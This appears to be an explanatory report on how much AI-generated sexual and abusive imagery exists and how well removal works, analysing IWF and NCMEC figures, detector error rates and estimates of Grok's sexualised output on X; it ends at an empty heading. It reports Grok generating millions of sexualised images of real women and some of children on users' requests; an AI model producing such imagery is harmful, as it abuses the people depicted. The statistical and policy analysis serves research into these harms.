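# Harmful AI-generated imagery: how much there is and how well removal works

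## What the imagery is, how it is made and spread, and what can be counted

Synthetic imagery is images or video that a generative AI model has made or altered. Some people use these models to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, depictions of child sexual abuse, and violent or extremist scenes. Claims about this material concern either its quantity (how much exists, how fast it grows, how many people see it) or the remedies (whether platforms remove it and whether safeguards in the models prevent its creation). A figure of either kind is hard to interpret without knowing what its author counted as an item and at what stage, from generation to removal, they counted it.

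*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history of this imagery in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of women celebrities with a face-swapping program. Such programs then required technical skill and gave uneven results. By December 2025, users of the social network X could get sexualised images of women and girls by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot.

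### The kinds of image and their disputed edges

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent. "Synthetic NCII" is NCII made with AI. Many people call it "deepfake pornography", a phrase that activists reject because "pornography" suggests the person agreed to take part.

Legal definitions of this imagery vary by jurisdiction. In England and Wales, creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent has been a crime under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* since 6 February 2026. The picture must look like a photograph or film of the person, and the person must appear to be an adult in an intimate state. Requesting such a picture is also an offence, even if nobody makes it, so police figures for that offence can include cases with no image. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the US federal law on non-consensual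 intimate imagery (NCII), a "digital forgery" must show an identifiable individual and be indistinguishable, to a reasonable person, from an authentic picture. A crude fake may therefore fall outside the US definition, but more pictures will meet it as models improve, even if people are trying to do the same things as before.

The meaning of "intimate" is also unsettled. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which defines the term in England, includes genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* refers to uncovered body parts and sexual acts. An image edited to show a woman in her underwear can therefore be intimate in England but fall outside the American definition, unless it also shows a sexual act. Even within the United Kingdom, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's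 *Are my images intimate?*, the definition depends on the region and the date of the offence, so different years are harder to compare.

Sexualised edits that stop short of nudity are common borderline cases. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) categorised the requests in 1,526 public conversations in which Grok had produced what they judged to be synthetic intimate imagery. Users asked for a change into a sexualised outfit in 54.1% of the conversations, and for clothing to be removed or more skin exposed in 42.2% (a conversation could fall into both categories). A count restricted to nudity would miss many of these edits. The British Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), published on 2 December, covers altered images that degrade or sexualise women, including images that are not intimate.

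Unlike NCII, which requires a real victim, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can show an invented person. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline that finds CSAM and has it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) defines AI CSAM as images or video of child sexual abuse created wholly or partly with generative AI. The child may be a known victim of past abuse, a child whose ordinary photograph someone altered, or entirely invented. In Britain, an image of an invented child is illegal whether or not it looks like a photograph. US federal prosecutors can use CSAM laws if the child is real but must use obscenity law if the image is entirely generated, and one district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such generated images. The European Union has no uniform ban. As a result, the same file may be counted in one country's statistics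 but not in another's.

Violent and extremist images may have no identifiable victim and may raise no question of consent. They are judged by their content and sometimes by their purpose, such as propaganda. The categories also overlap, so totals from separate studies cannot simply be added together. For example, sadism is one of the grounds on which British assessors place CSAM in Category A, the most severe class, so a single image can be both violent and sexual.

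The laws also differ in which acts they punish. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the rules on sexual deepfakes of adults. South Korea punishes creating, possessing and watching them. The main US federal offences cover publishing them or threatening to, and Australian federal law focuses on transmitting them. Crime figures from these three countries therefore measure different conduct.

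Careful human judges also disagree. Three of the researchers in the Grok study labelled the same 200 conversations and differed over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate. They could not determine consent at all. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the user wrote as though they were the person in the picture, and the researchers could not tell from the conversation whether this was true.

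### How a model makes a picture

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Software splits the user's written request, called a prompt, into small pieces called tokens, which the model links to visual concepts such as shapes, textures and kinds of object. Many systems then start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. An image-editing model takes a photograph as well as a prompt, and can keep the face in the photograph while redrawing the rest.

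Because the model learns concepts, it can combine them in ways that appear in no training picture. A model that has learned what children and sexual activity look like may be able to combine the two. Ding and colleagues note that models can produce CSAM even after their developers have filtered the training data.

The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of pictures. One efficient form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and produces a small add-on file. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 custom models on a single dark web forum in December 2025, some built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. A count of images does not include such files, though each can generate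 any number of new pictures.

The possible safeguards depend on who holds the model's parameters. In a hosted service, the model runs on the operator's computers, so the operator receives every request and can refuse it, inspect the picture before handing it over, and keep records. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. On a private machine it has no operator, and the user can switch off any filter that came with it. Offenders on the forums that the foundation watches warn one another that they could be traced through hosted services, and they prefer models they can run themselves. A low rate of abuse on a large hosted service is therefore weak evidence about what these offenders produce.

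Nudify services are apps, sites or bots that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude or sexual one. They are also usually hosted, but their operators sell what a mainstream operator would try to block. Most of these services do not disclose which model they run, so outsiders can rarely trace an image back to a developer.

### One image, four steps

Suppose a man wants a nude picture of a former colleague. He may find a nudify service through a search engine, an advertisement or an app store; one audit that Ding and colleagues cite found a route to such services within the first twenty results on Google, Yahoo and Bing. He then copies a photograph of her from her public profile and uploads it to the service, which generates the picture in private. Finally, he shares it on a social network, on a site devoted to such images or in a group chat.

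Each step leaves a different trace. Visits to the service show up in traffic estimates, while copying the photograph leaves almost no trace. If the service keeps logs, they record the generation. Only posting the picture puts it where a researcher or the woman might find it. He may stop at the third step, or use the picture to threaten her without ever posting it. If he posts it, one picture can become hundreds of copies, so "the number of images" could mean pictures generated, different pictures in circulation, or copies.

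Fontana and colleagues explain that an image generator built into a social network combines making an image with publishing it. On X, the photograph is often already in the woman's own post. A user replies to it and asks Grok for an edit, and the result appears underneath as a public post. This leaves no time for anyone to intervene before publication, but it also lets researchers sample acts of generation that would otherwise be private.

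### Where a safeguard can act

There are eight points along this path at which somebody can intervene.

| Point | What can be done | Who can do it | Effect on an open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out abusive or sexual pictures | Developer | Some, until a user fine-tunes the model |
| Model | Weaken or remove an ability after training | Developer | Some, until a user fine-tunes the model |
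| Request | Refuse a prompt or a photograph | Operator of a hosted service | None |
| Output | Check the picture before delivering it | Operator of a hosted service | None |
| Upload | Match a post against known images, or classify it | Platform | Only if the picture reaches a platform |
| Report | Take an item down after a complaint | Platform | Only if somebody finds it and complains |
| Search result | Drop links to images or to nudify services | Search engine | Makes pictures and tools harder to find |
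| Hosting | Stop serving a site or a model file | Hosting company or code repository | Slows new downloads; existing copies still work |

App stores, advertising networks and payment companies can also make the tool harder to get or less profitable. Many nudify websites rely on the same few hosting companies. Ding and colleagues report that the publication Indicator audited 85 of these sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62.

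Lawmakers have mostly targeted individuals. Of 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly addressed technology companies or tools. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has since made it an offence to make or supply the tools used to create such images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

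A test at one stage of making or spreading abusive images measures only that stage. For example, if a hosted service refuses 95% of the abusive prompts in a test, the result shows how that service handles those prompts. It doesn't show how many abusive images exist afterwards, because that depends on where the refused users went.

### Stock, flow, exposure and the errors of a detector

Stock is how much material exists at a given moment, flow is how much is added over a period, and exposure is how often people see it. A hypothetical platform has 500 synthetic NCII images online at the start of a month. During the month, users upload 100,000 new images, of which 1,000 are synthetic NCII. An automatic detector flags 1,800 of the new uploads, 900 of which are NCII, and the platform deletes all 1,800.

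| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Harmful share of a stated total, here new uploads | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 900 ÷ 1,800 | 50% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the detector flags | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items flagged by mistake | 900 ÷ 99,000 | 0.9% |

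The flow is 1,000 new images. At 90% recall, the detector misses 100 of them, and the stock grows from 500 to 600 because nobody removes the old ones. Exposure also depends on how long each image stays up. If each deleted image had 10 views before removal and each missed one had 500, the new images had 59,000 views in total, about 85% of them from the 100 images the detector missed.

Half of the deletions were mistakes, even with a false-positive rate below 1%, because harmless uploads outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Precision falls as harmful images get rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 uploads were harmful, the same detector would correctly flag about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 908 harmless ones, so precision would drop to 9%. A precision figure from a test set that is half harmful images is therefore a poor guide to performance on a real platform.

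The raw number of flags is also a poor estimate of how many images are harmful. In this example, it would put prevalence at 1.8%, when the true figure is 1%. Multiplying the flags by precision and dividing by recall gives the correct count (1,800 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000), but recall is hard to measure because it requires searching the unflagged images for misses. Here, 100 of the 98,200 unflagged images are harmful, or roughly one in 980. A reviewer who checked 100 unflagged images at random would find no misses about nine times in ten, and might conclude that the detector catches everything.

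A rise in removals can also mean either that the platform is removing a larger share of harmful images or that more are being uploaded. For example, a platform might remove 450 harmful images in one month and 900 in a later one. If 1,000 were uploaded in each month, the share removed rose from 45% to 90%, and the number left online fell from 550 to 100. If uploads instead doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the share removed stayed at 45%, and the number left online doubled from 550 to 1,100. Distinguishing between these cases requires an estimate of uploads that does not come from the removal system itself.

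Hotline counts raise the same difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The foundation's analysts search for material as well as receiving reports, and they record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. More production, more searching or better labelling would each raise the count. Growing realism would lower it, because analysts record a convincing fake without a label as a photograph. Production probably did grow, because the tools have become much easier to use, but the count cannot show by how much.

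## Reading the figures from hotlines and reporting systems

Most public figures on AI CSAM come from two non-profits, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation. For 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports and the IWF counted 491. Much of that gap comes from differences in who files the reports and what each organisation counts as a report.

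### How a report arrives

US law requires American companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports of all kinds for the year. Members of the public filed fewer than 1% of them, and just over 300 companies filed the rest. Five companies filed more than three quarters of all reports, so the total depends heavily on how a few firms search their own systems.

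A company's report may include files, details of the user and a possible location. NCMEC's software recognises files that analysts have labelled before, so staff can concentrate on newer ones. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police. It calls the report a "referral" if the report gives the police enough to act on, and "informational" if not. It also uses "informational" for viral imagery that companies have reported many times.

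One report can contain many files. Companies attached 61.8 million files in 2025, about three per report, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. A rise in reports can therefore come from old pictures that are circulating again.

At the IWF, a report usually concerns one web address. The public, companies, police and other hotlines send addresses in, and analysts find more. An analyst assesses each page under UK law and confirms the report if the page contains criminal imagery of child sexual abuse, links to it or advertises it, so a confirmed report may concern a page with no abuse image on it. Analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to IWF (2026), the summary of the organisation's annual report. Hotlines pass reports to one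 another, so adding their totals together can count the same page more than once.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. That is a 14-fold rise followed by a 22-fold one. The category is broad, however. As NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains, it takes in chats and other activity with some connection to generative AI, as well as pictures that staff have labelled as AI-generated. The 2025 total breaks down like this:

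| What the reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' submissions, with no actionable information | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM that companies identified in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate AI CSAM with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without text prompts | 145,000+ |
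| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |
| **Sum of these groups** | **about 1,430,000** |
| **Remainder** | **about 70,000** |

Rounding may explain part of the remainder, since most of these figures are minimums. A second version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* that leaves out Amazon's reports gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000". It puts more than 200,000 reports in the unclear group, compared with 133,000 in the first version. With the larger figure, the parts add up to about 397,000, close to the total, so most of the missing 70,000 were probably reports too vague to classify.

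Amazon submitted 73% of the 1.5 million reports, all concerning potential CSAM that it detected in datasets for training AI models. These detections suggest that abuse imagery had got into the datasets, but they are not evidence that anyone used a model to make it. The reports also contained no information about an offender or a victim that the police could use. NCMEC lists Amazon AI Services, X.AI (the developer of Grok) and the chatbot company Character Technologies among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough detail to show where the offence took place. It notes that Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

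Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total of AI-related reports is about six times the 2024 total, assuming the 2024 figure included few reports like Amazon's. Excluding Amazon's reports also lowers the AI-related share of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 from about 7% to about 2%.

NCMEC also gives a narrower figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. This figure combines three rows in the table (7,000, 30,000 and 145,000), and the largest is the hardest to interpret. In those 145,000 cases, a user submitted a CSAM file to an AI tool without typing an instruction. That is serious in itself, but the report doesn't necessarily mean that the tool produced a new image. NCMEC's wording for this group varies between using AI to "engage or alter" a file and using it to "alter or manipulate" one.

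Only the 7,000 or so reports in the third row clearly concern finished AI CSAM, and they make up less than 0.5% of the headline total. That count is a poor estimate of how much users generated, though, because one report can contain many images, some of the attempts presumably succeeded, and the unclear group may include more cases.

### The IWF's 14%, 154% and 26,385%

The IWF published three very different growth rates for 2025. In March, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reported that analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, up 14%. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* adds that these files came from 491 reports, up 154% from 193. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of 26,385%.

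The measured increase in still images depends on which files are counted. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 7,644 AI files for 2024. Of these, 7,063 looked like photographs or film, and UK law treats such images as it treats real ones. The other 581 were "prohibited images", such as cartoons, which fall under a separate law. The 14% increase is measured from the 7,063. If prohibited images are included in both years, the increase is 6%.

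| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic AI files | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images among them | about 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Realistic files per report | 37 | 16 | −55% |
| Prohibited AI files, counted separately | 581 | 82 | −86% |

The number of still images fell by about a third in a year the IWF called a record. The 2024 figure of 7,050 is correct only if all 13 videos were realistic, but there are too few videos to change the result much. The IWF has also published a two-year total of 15,036 files, which implies 7,007 for 2024 and would make the fall 34%.

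Several things could have caused this fall. The IWF's analysts have seen people move from stills to video as developers released open-source video models in 2025, though the IWF doesn't record this systematically. Analysts may also have searched different sites or recognised fewer stills as synthetic. The fall did not last. *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*, by the German-language Belgian broadcaster BRF, reports that the IWF examined 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2024. BRF compares this with 4,512 for all of 2025, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data.

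The number of videos also rose sharply in absolute terms, but the percentage increase is so large mostly because the starting number was tiny. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the growth rate would have been about half as high, even with the same 2025 total. The 3,443 videos found in 2025 came from at most 491 reports, an average of at least seven per report, so a few pages with large collections could change the total substantially.

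The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The Japan Times reported that IWF analysts recorded 210 webpages with AI material in the first half of 2025, up 400% from 42 a year earlier. Over the full year, reports rose 154%. Growth looked slower because the 2024 count had risen steeply after June.

The Independent's headline *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is accurate because the figure refers to reports. A reader who takes the 154% as growth in the number of images and videos would overstate that growth elevenfold.

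IWF analysts also compared severity, placing 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe class, against 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that people are using AI to create more violent content. AI still images were more likely than other criminal stills to be in either the most severe class (23% against 15%) or the least severe (64% against 50%). The AI figures cover only files that analysts found and recognised as synthetic.

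### AI's share of the total

IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), published in January, gives an overall total of 312,030 confirmed reports for 2025, up 7%. The later annual report gives 311,610. Dividing the 8,029 AI files by the January total produces a meaningless figure (2.6%), because the total counts reports, not files. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* has the total for still images, and the annual report has the total for videos.

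| Unit | AI-generated | All | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports | 491 | 312,030 | 0.16% |
| Still images | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1.0% |
| Videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |
| Images and videos together | 8,029 | 512,980 | 1.6% |

AI-generated material accounts for about one in 640 reports, one in 100 images and one in 18 videos. Its share of reports is low partly because the 312,030 reports include pages that only link to CSAM or advertise it.

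NCMEC's data point to a similarly small share of files recognised as AI-generated. Its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, and labelled more than 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. Even if staff had categorised all 158,000 in 2025, these would make up about 1.1% of the files labelled that year.

### Deciding that an image is synthetic

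All of these shares depend on someone recognising AI images. IWF analysts do this mainly from a file's source and its metadata (the hidden information stored with it). They can tell from the source if a forum user describes how they made a picture or a seller advertises it as AI-generated. Metadata sometimes includes the names of the model and software. But people can strip out metadata, and a picture copied to another site no longer appears with the original discussion. Analysts could therefore record one copy of an image as AI-generated and another as a photograph.

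The Internet Watch Foundation reports that its analysts can identify some images as synthetic only because they recognise a victim of past abuse and know that the scene never happened. They can't use this method when the child is invented, or is a real child they have never seen before.

Visual clues have become much less useful for identifying AI-generated imagery. In 2023, the typical AI image showed a single child standing like a mannequin, with even lighting and a glossy finish. The synthetic videos analysts documented in 2024 flickered and moved jerkily. By 2025, many images were grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs, and some makers seemed to add such flaws on purpose. Analysts now find few irregularities beyond slight blurring, although videos with several people may still contain distorted figures in the background.

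Recognised AI images are such a small part of the total that missing even a small share of AI images among the rest can greatly affect the count. In 2025, the IWF recorded 444,712 criminal images that it did not identify as AI-generated. If 1% of those were AI-generated, the true number of AI images would be about 9,000, nearly double the published 4,586.

If analysts become better or worse at recognising AI images, the reported trend can also be the opposite of the real one. Suppose, for illustration, that they recognised 80% of the AI stills they saw in 2024 but only 50% in 2025. The true numbers would be about 8,800 and 9,200, a 4% rise instead of the reported 35% fall.

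Companies label far fewer files as AI-generated than NCMEC does. The CyberTipline form has let them mark such files since October 2023. They marked just over 11,000 from 2023 to 2025, compared with the 158,000 that NCMEC's staff categorised. Some companies may have been unable to tell, and others may have left the box empty. A researcher who relied on the companies' labels would get a total about one-fourteenth of NCMEC's from the same reports.

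Sometimes the person in the picture can say whether it is real. Since 2025, British under-18s who report nude or sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service have been able to say that they believe an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 397 reports with suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026. A child's knowledge of whether an image is real does not become less reliable as models improve. But the count covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI, includes images that were not criminal, and misses children who don't know that an image exists or don't report it. Some of the early growth may also come from children getting used to the new option.

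### Undercounting and changes in reporting

The hotlines argue that their figures are minimums. IWF analysts cannot see what people generate on their own computers or share through encrypted networks, and they probably miss some convincing fakes. The IWF's count of 8,029 files is therefore good evidence that at least roughly that many existed in places its analysts could reach. The IWF warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

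NCMEC's 1.5 million reports can't serve as a minimum count of AI-made images, because most of them concern something else. The 158,000 files that its staff categorised are better suited to this, but they may include several copies of the same picture.

Even a reliable minimum count may be a poor guide to growth, since it can rise simply because hotlines learn of more of what already existed. For example, online platforms submitted 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Between those years, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which made this reporting compulsory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and does not suggest that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

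The count of AI-related reports can be distorted in the same way, because Amazon filed nearly three quarters of them in 2025. If Amazon filed none in 2026 and reports from everyone else doubled, the total would still fall by almost half, from 1.5 million to about 800,000.

The rise in the IWF's count of AI videos most plausibly reflects a real and large increase, though its size is uncertain. The IWF acknowledges that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. A general increase in searching is unlikely to explain the rise, since confirmed reports of all kinds grew by only 7% in 2025. Analysts may have spent more time on sites where people post AI videos, but they were already watching for such videos in 2024, and the fully synthetic ones they found were crude. It is hard to believe that they missed thousands of realistic ones that year. The surge also coincided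 with the release of several open-source video models.

Some evidence of growth comes from outside the reporting systems. Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children, told the IWF in January 2026 that the number of callers who described using AI to view or create sexual images of children had doubled in a year. People who phone a helpline are an unusual group, and publicity about AI may have made them more willing to mention it. But the number of these callers does not depend on where analysts search or how companies file reports, and it rose far less than NCMEC's total, which increased 22-fold.

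## Estimating a service's output from a sample: Grok on X

Hotlines can count only what reaches them or what their analysts find. Grok's replies on X are public, so researchers can sample its output. In January 2026, several groups did so to estimate how many sexualised images it was making.

During 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people. On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering photographs on the site. Two days later Elon Musk, whose companies own X and Grok, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

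X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. By then French and British authorities had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon went on to sue in November, and that Virginia accuses Musk's companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users. The company that runs Grok replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

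### From 20,000 images to three million

The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. CCDH drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify each one. The tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH scaled that share up to 3,002,712 images in a table that The Decoder reproduces in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample therefore stands for 231 on X. Researchers also need to check the classifier against human judgement before scaling up, and in this case that check matters more than the sample size.

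The sample has to be random because any other way of choosing images can change the share. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a sample of roughly 500 posts that a doctoral researcher in Dublin collected. Nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Multiplying that share by 4.6 million would not give a reliable count of such images, because Grok may have refused some of the requests. Also, if the researcher found the posts by looking for such requests, the share would be high regardless of what else Grok was making.

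The total also needs checking, because an error in it causes a proportional error in the estimate. Here two totals roughly agree. Conger and colleagues got their total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It covers nine of the eleven days in CCDH's period. CCDH's total is about 0.2 million higher, which is plausible because the two extra days came before the surge.

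### How far chance could have moved the result

A different random 20,000 images would have given a slightly different share. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If researchers drew many such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For CCDH the margin is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Scaled up to Grok's total output, the range is 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The size of the total hardly affects the margin on the share, so a sample of 20,000 would still have a margin of about 0.7 percentage points if Grok had made 4.6 billion images.

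CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled that count up to an estimate of 23,338. For a rare category like this one, the margin on the count is roughly 1.96 times its square root, so chance could have moved the 101 by about 20 either way. The scaled range is therefore about 19,000 to 28,000. This margin of roughly 20%, compared with 1% for the estimate of three million, makes the last four digits of 23,338 meaningless. CCDH's average of one such image every 41 seconds is the same estimate spread over eleven days, and the margin gives a range of one every 34 to 51 seconds.

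Later writers have made the estimate sound firmer than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, so the true number could be several thousand lower even if CCDH classified every picture correctly. The images are also not necessarily CSAM. CCDH counted sexualised images of children, which include pictures of children in swimwear, and The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Some of the pictures may well be illegal, but there is no estimate from the sample of how many.

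### Why the estimates run from 41% to 65%

Conger and colleagues put the sexualised share at 41% or more. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, that 53% of Grok's images showed people in "minimal attire". All three estimates come from samples of the same account, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
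| Images classified | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000 | 20,000, with no filter for content |
| Dates of those images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Photorealistic image of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised image of a woman | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
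| Classifier | An AI tool | One model to find women, another to judge whether the image was sexual | Google's Gemini |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Margin from chance alone | ±0.7 points | ±0.1 points | ±0.7 points |
| Scaled-up number | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

The margins for the New York Times and AI Forensics assume that their samples behaved like random ones, but neither group says they did. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from only about 8,500 users, and pictures requested by the same person tend to resemble each other. Even if the sample carried only as much information as 8,500 independent images, its margin would be about 1.1 points. The highest and lowest estimates are 24 points apart. Even a random sample of 200 images would have a margin under 7 points, so chance can explain almost none of that gap.

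Differences in definition can explain much more of the gap between estimates than sampling error can. Bouchaud's results make it possible to change the definition while keeping the images, dates and classifier the same. Of the people in minimal attire, 81% appeared to be women, so counting only women would cut the share from 53% to about 43%. That drop is about 15 times the sampling margin and would bring the share within two points of the New York Times figure.

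CCDH's estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images includes men and children as well as women. If women made up 81% of these too, there would be about 2.4 million images of women, which would explain roughly half the difference from the other estimate of 1.8 million. The Independent attributes a figure of "almost two million" for women to CCDH, which would explain most of the difference, but the newspaper may have confused this with the other estimate.

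The rest of the gap probably has several causes. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear. Conger and colleagues counted an image only if a model judged it sexual, and their article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may not flag an ordinary bikini picture. They also describe their 41% as conservative. The dates also matter, because six of Bouchaud's eight days came before Musk's posts. To separate the effects of the dates and the definitions, someone would have to classify one set of images under all three definitions.

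Other figures from the same weeks use different units. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. That is about 160,000 in a day, compared with daily averages of 200,000 in the New York Times estimate and 273,000 in CCDH's. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence, in which requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January. The peak day of requests is lower than the average day of images, so either the counts cover different things or single requests often produced several images.

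Conger and colleagues also compare Grok's 1.8 million images in nine days with the 43,000 sexual deepfake videos that the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted at its peak in 2023. The forum's figure is a total of videos accumulated over time, whereas Grok's counts still images made in a short period, many of which would have been too mild for the forum. The comparison supports the claim that Grok made sexualised images unusually fast, but not that it made 40 times as much of the same material.

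### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

A larger sample does not correct a classifier's systematic errors, which cancel out only if the classifier wrongly flags as many images as it misses. If CCDH's tool caught 95% of the sexualised images, but 10% of the images it flagged were not sexualised, the corrected count would be 12,995 × 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 12,311, which is 61.6% of the sample. The estimate for X would then fall by about 160,000 images, five times the sampling margin.

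The published checks are too limited to rule out errors of this size. Bouchaud examined 100 images by hand and reports that the results confirmed the shares. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a classifier that overstated the share by five points could easily have passed. Conger and colleagues reviewed "a selection" of posts but don't say how many. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, called the sample "manually reviewed", while CCDH's table describes an "AI-assisted analysis". Both descriptions could be true if people checked some of the tool's decisions.

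The count of children is especially prone to error, because the rarer the images sought, the larger the share of flagged images that are false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, it would produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of 20,000, roughly equal to the reported count of 101. Such a count is useful only if a person has checked every flagged image.

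Bouchaud did this for a similar category and got a much lower result. Gemini judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Sampling error could put the count anywhere from 19 to 41, still far below CCDH's 101. At Bouchaud's rate, CCDH's total would contain about 7,000 such images instead of 23,000.

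The different dates may explain some of this difference. The definitions may too, because CCDH's covers sexual poses as well as clothing. Bouchaud would also have missed any child whom Gemini took for an adult. Even a careful human must partly guess the age of a person in a generated picture, and because the group is so small, a slight change in who the judge thinks looks under 18 could reclassify a large fraction of it.

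### What a sample of public replies leaves out

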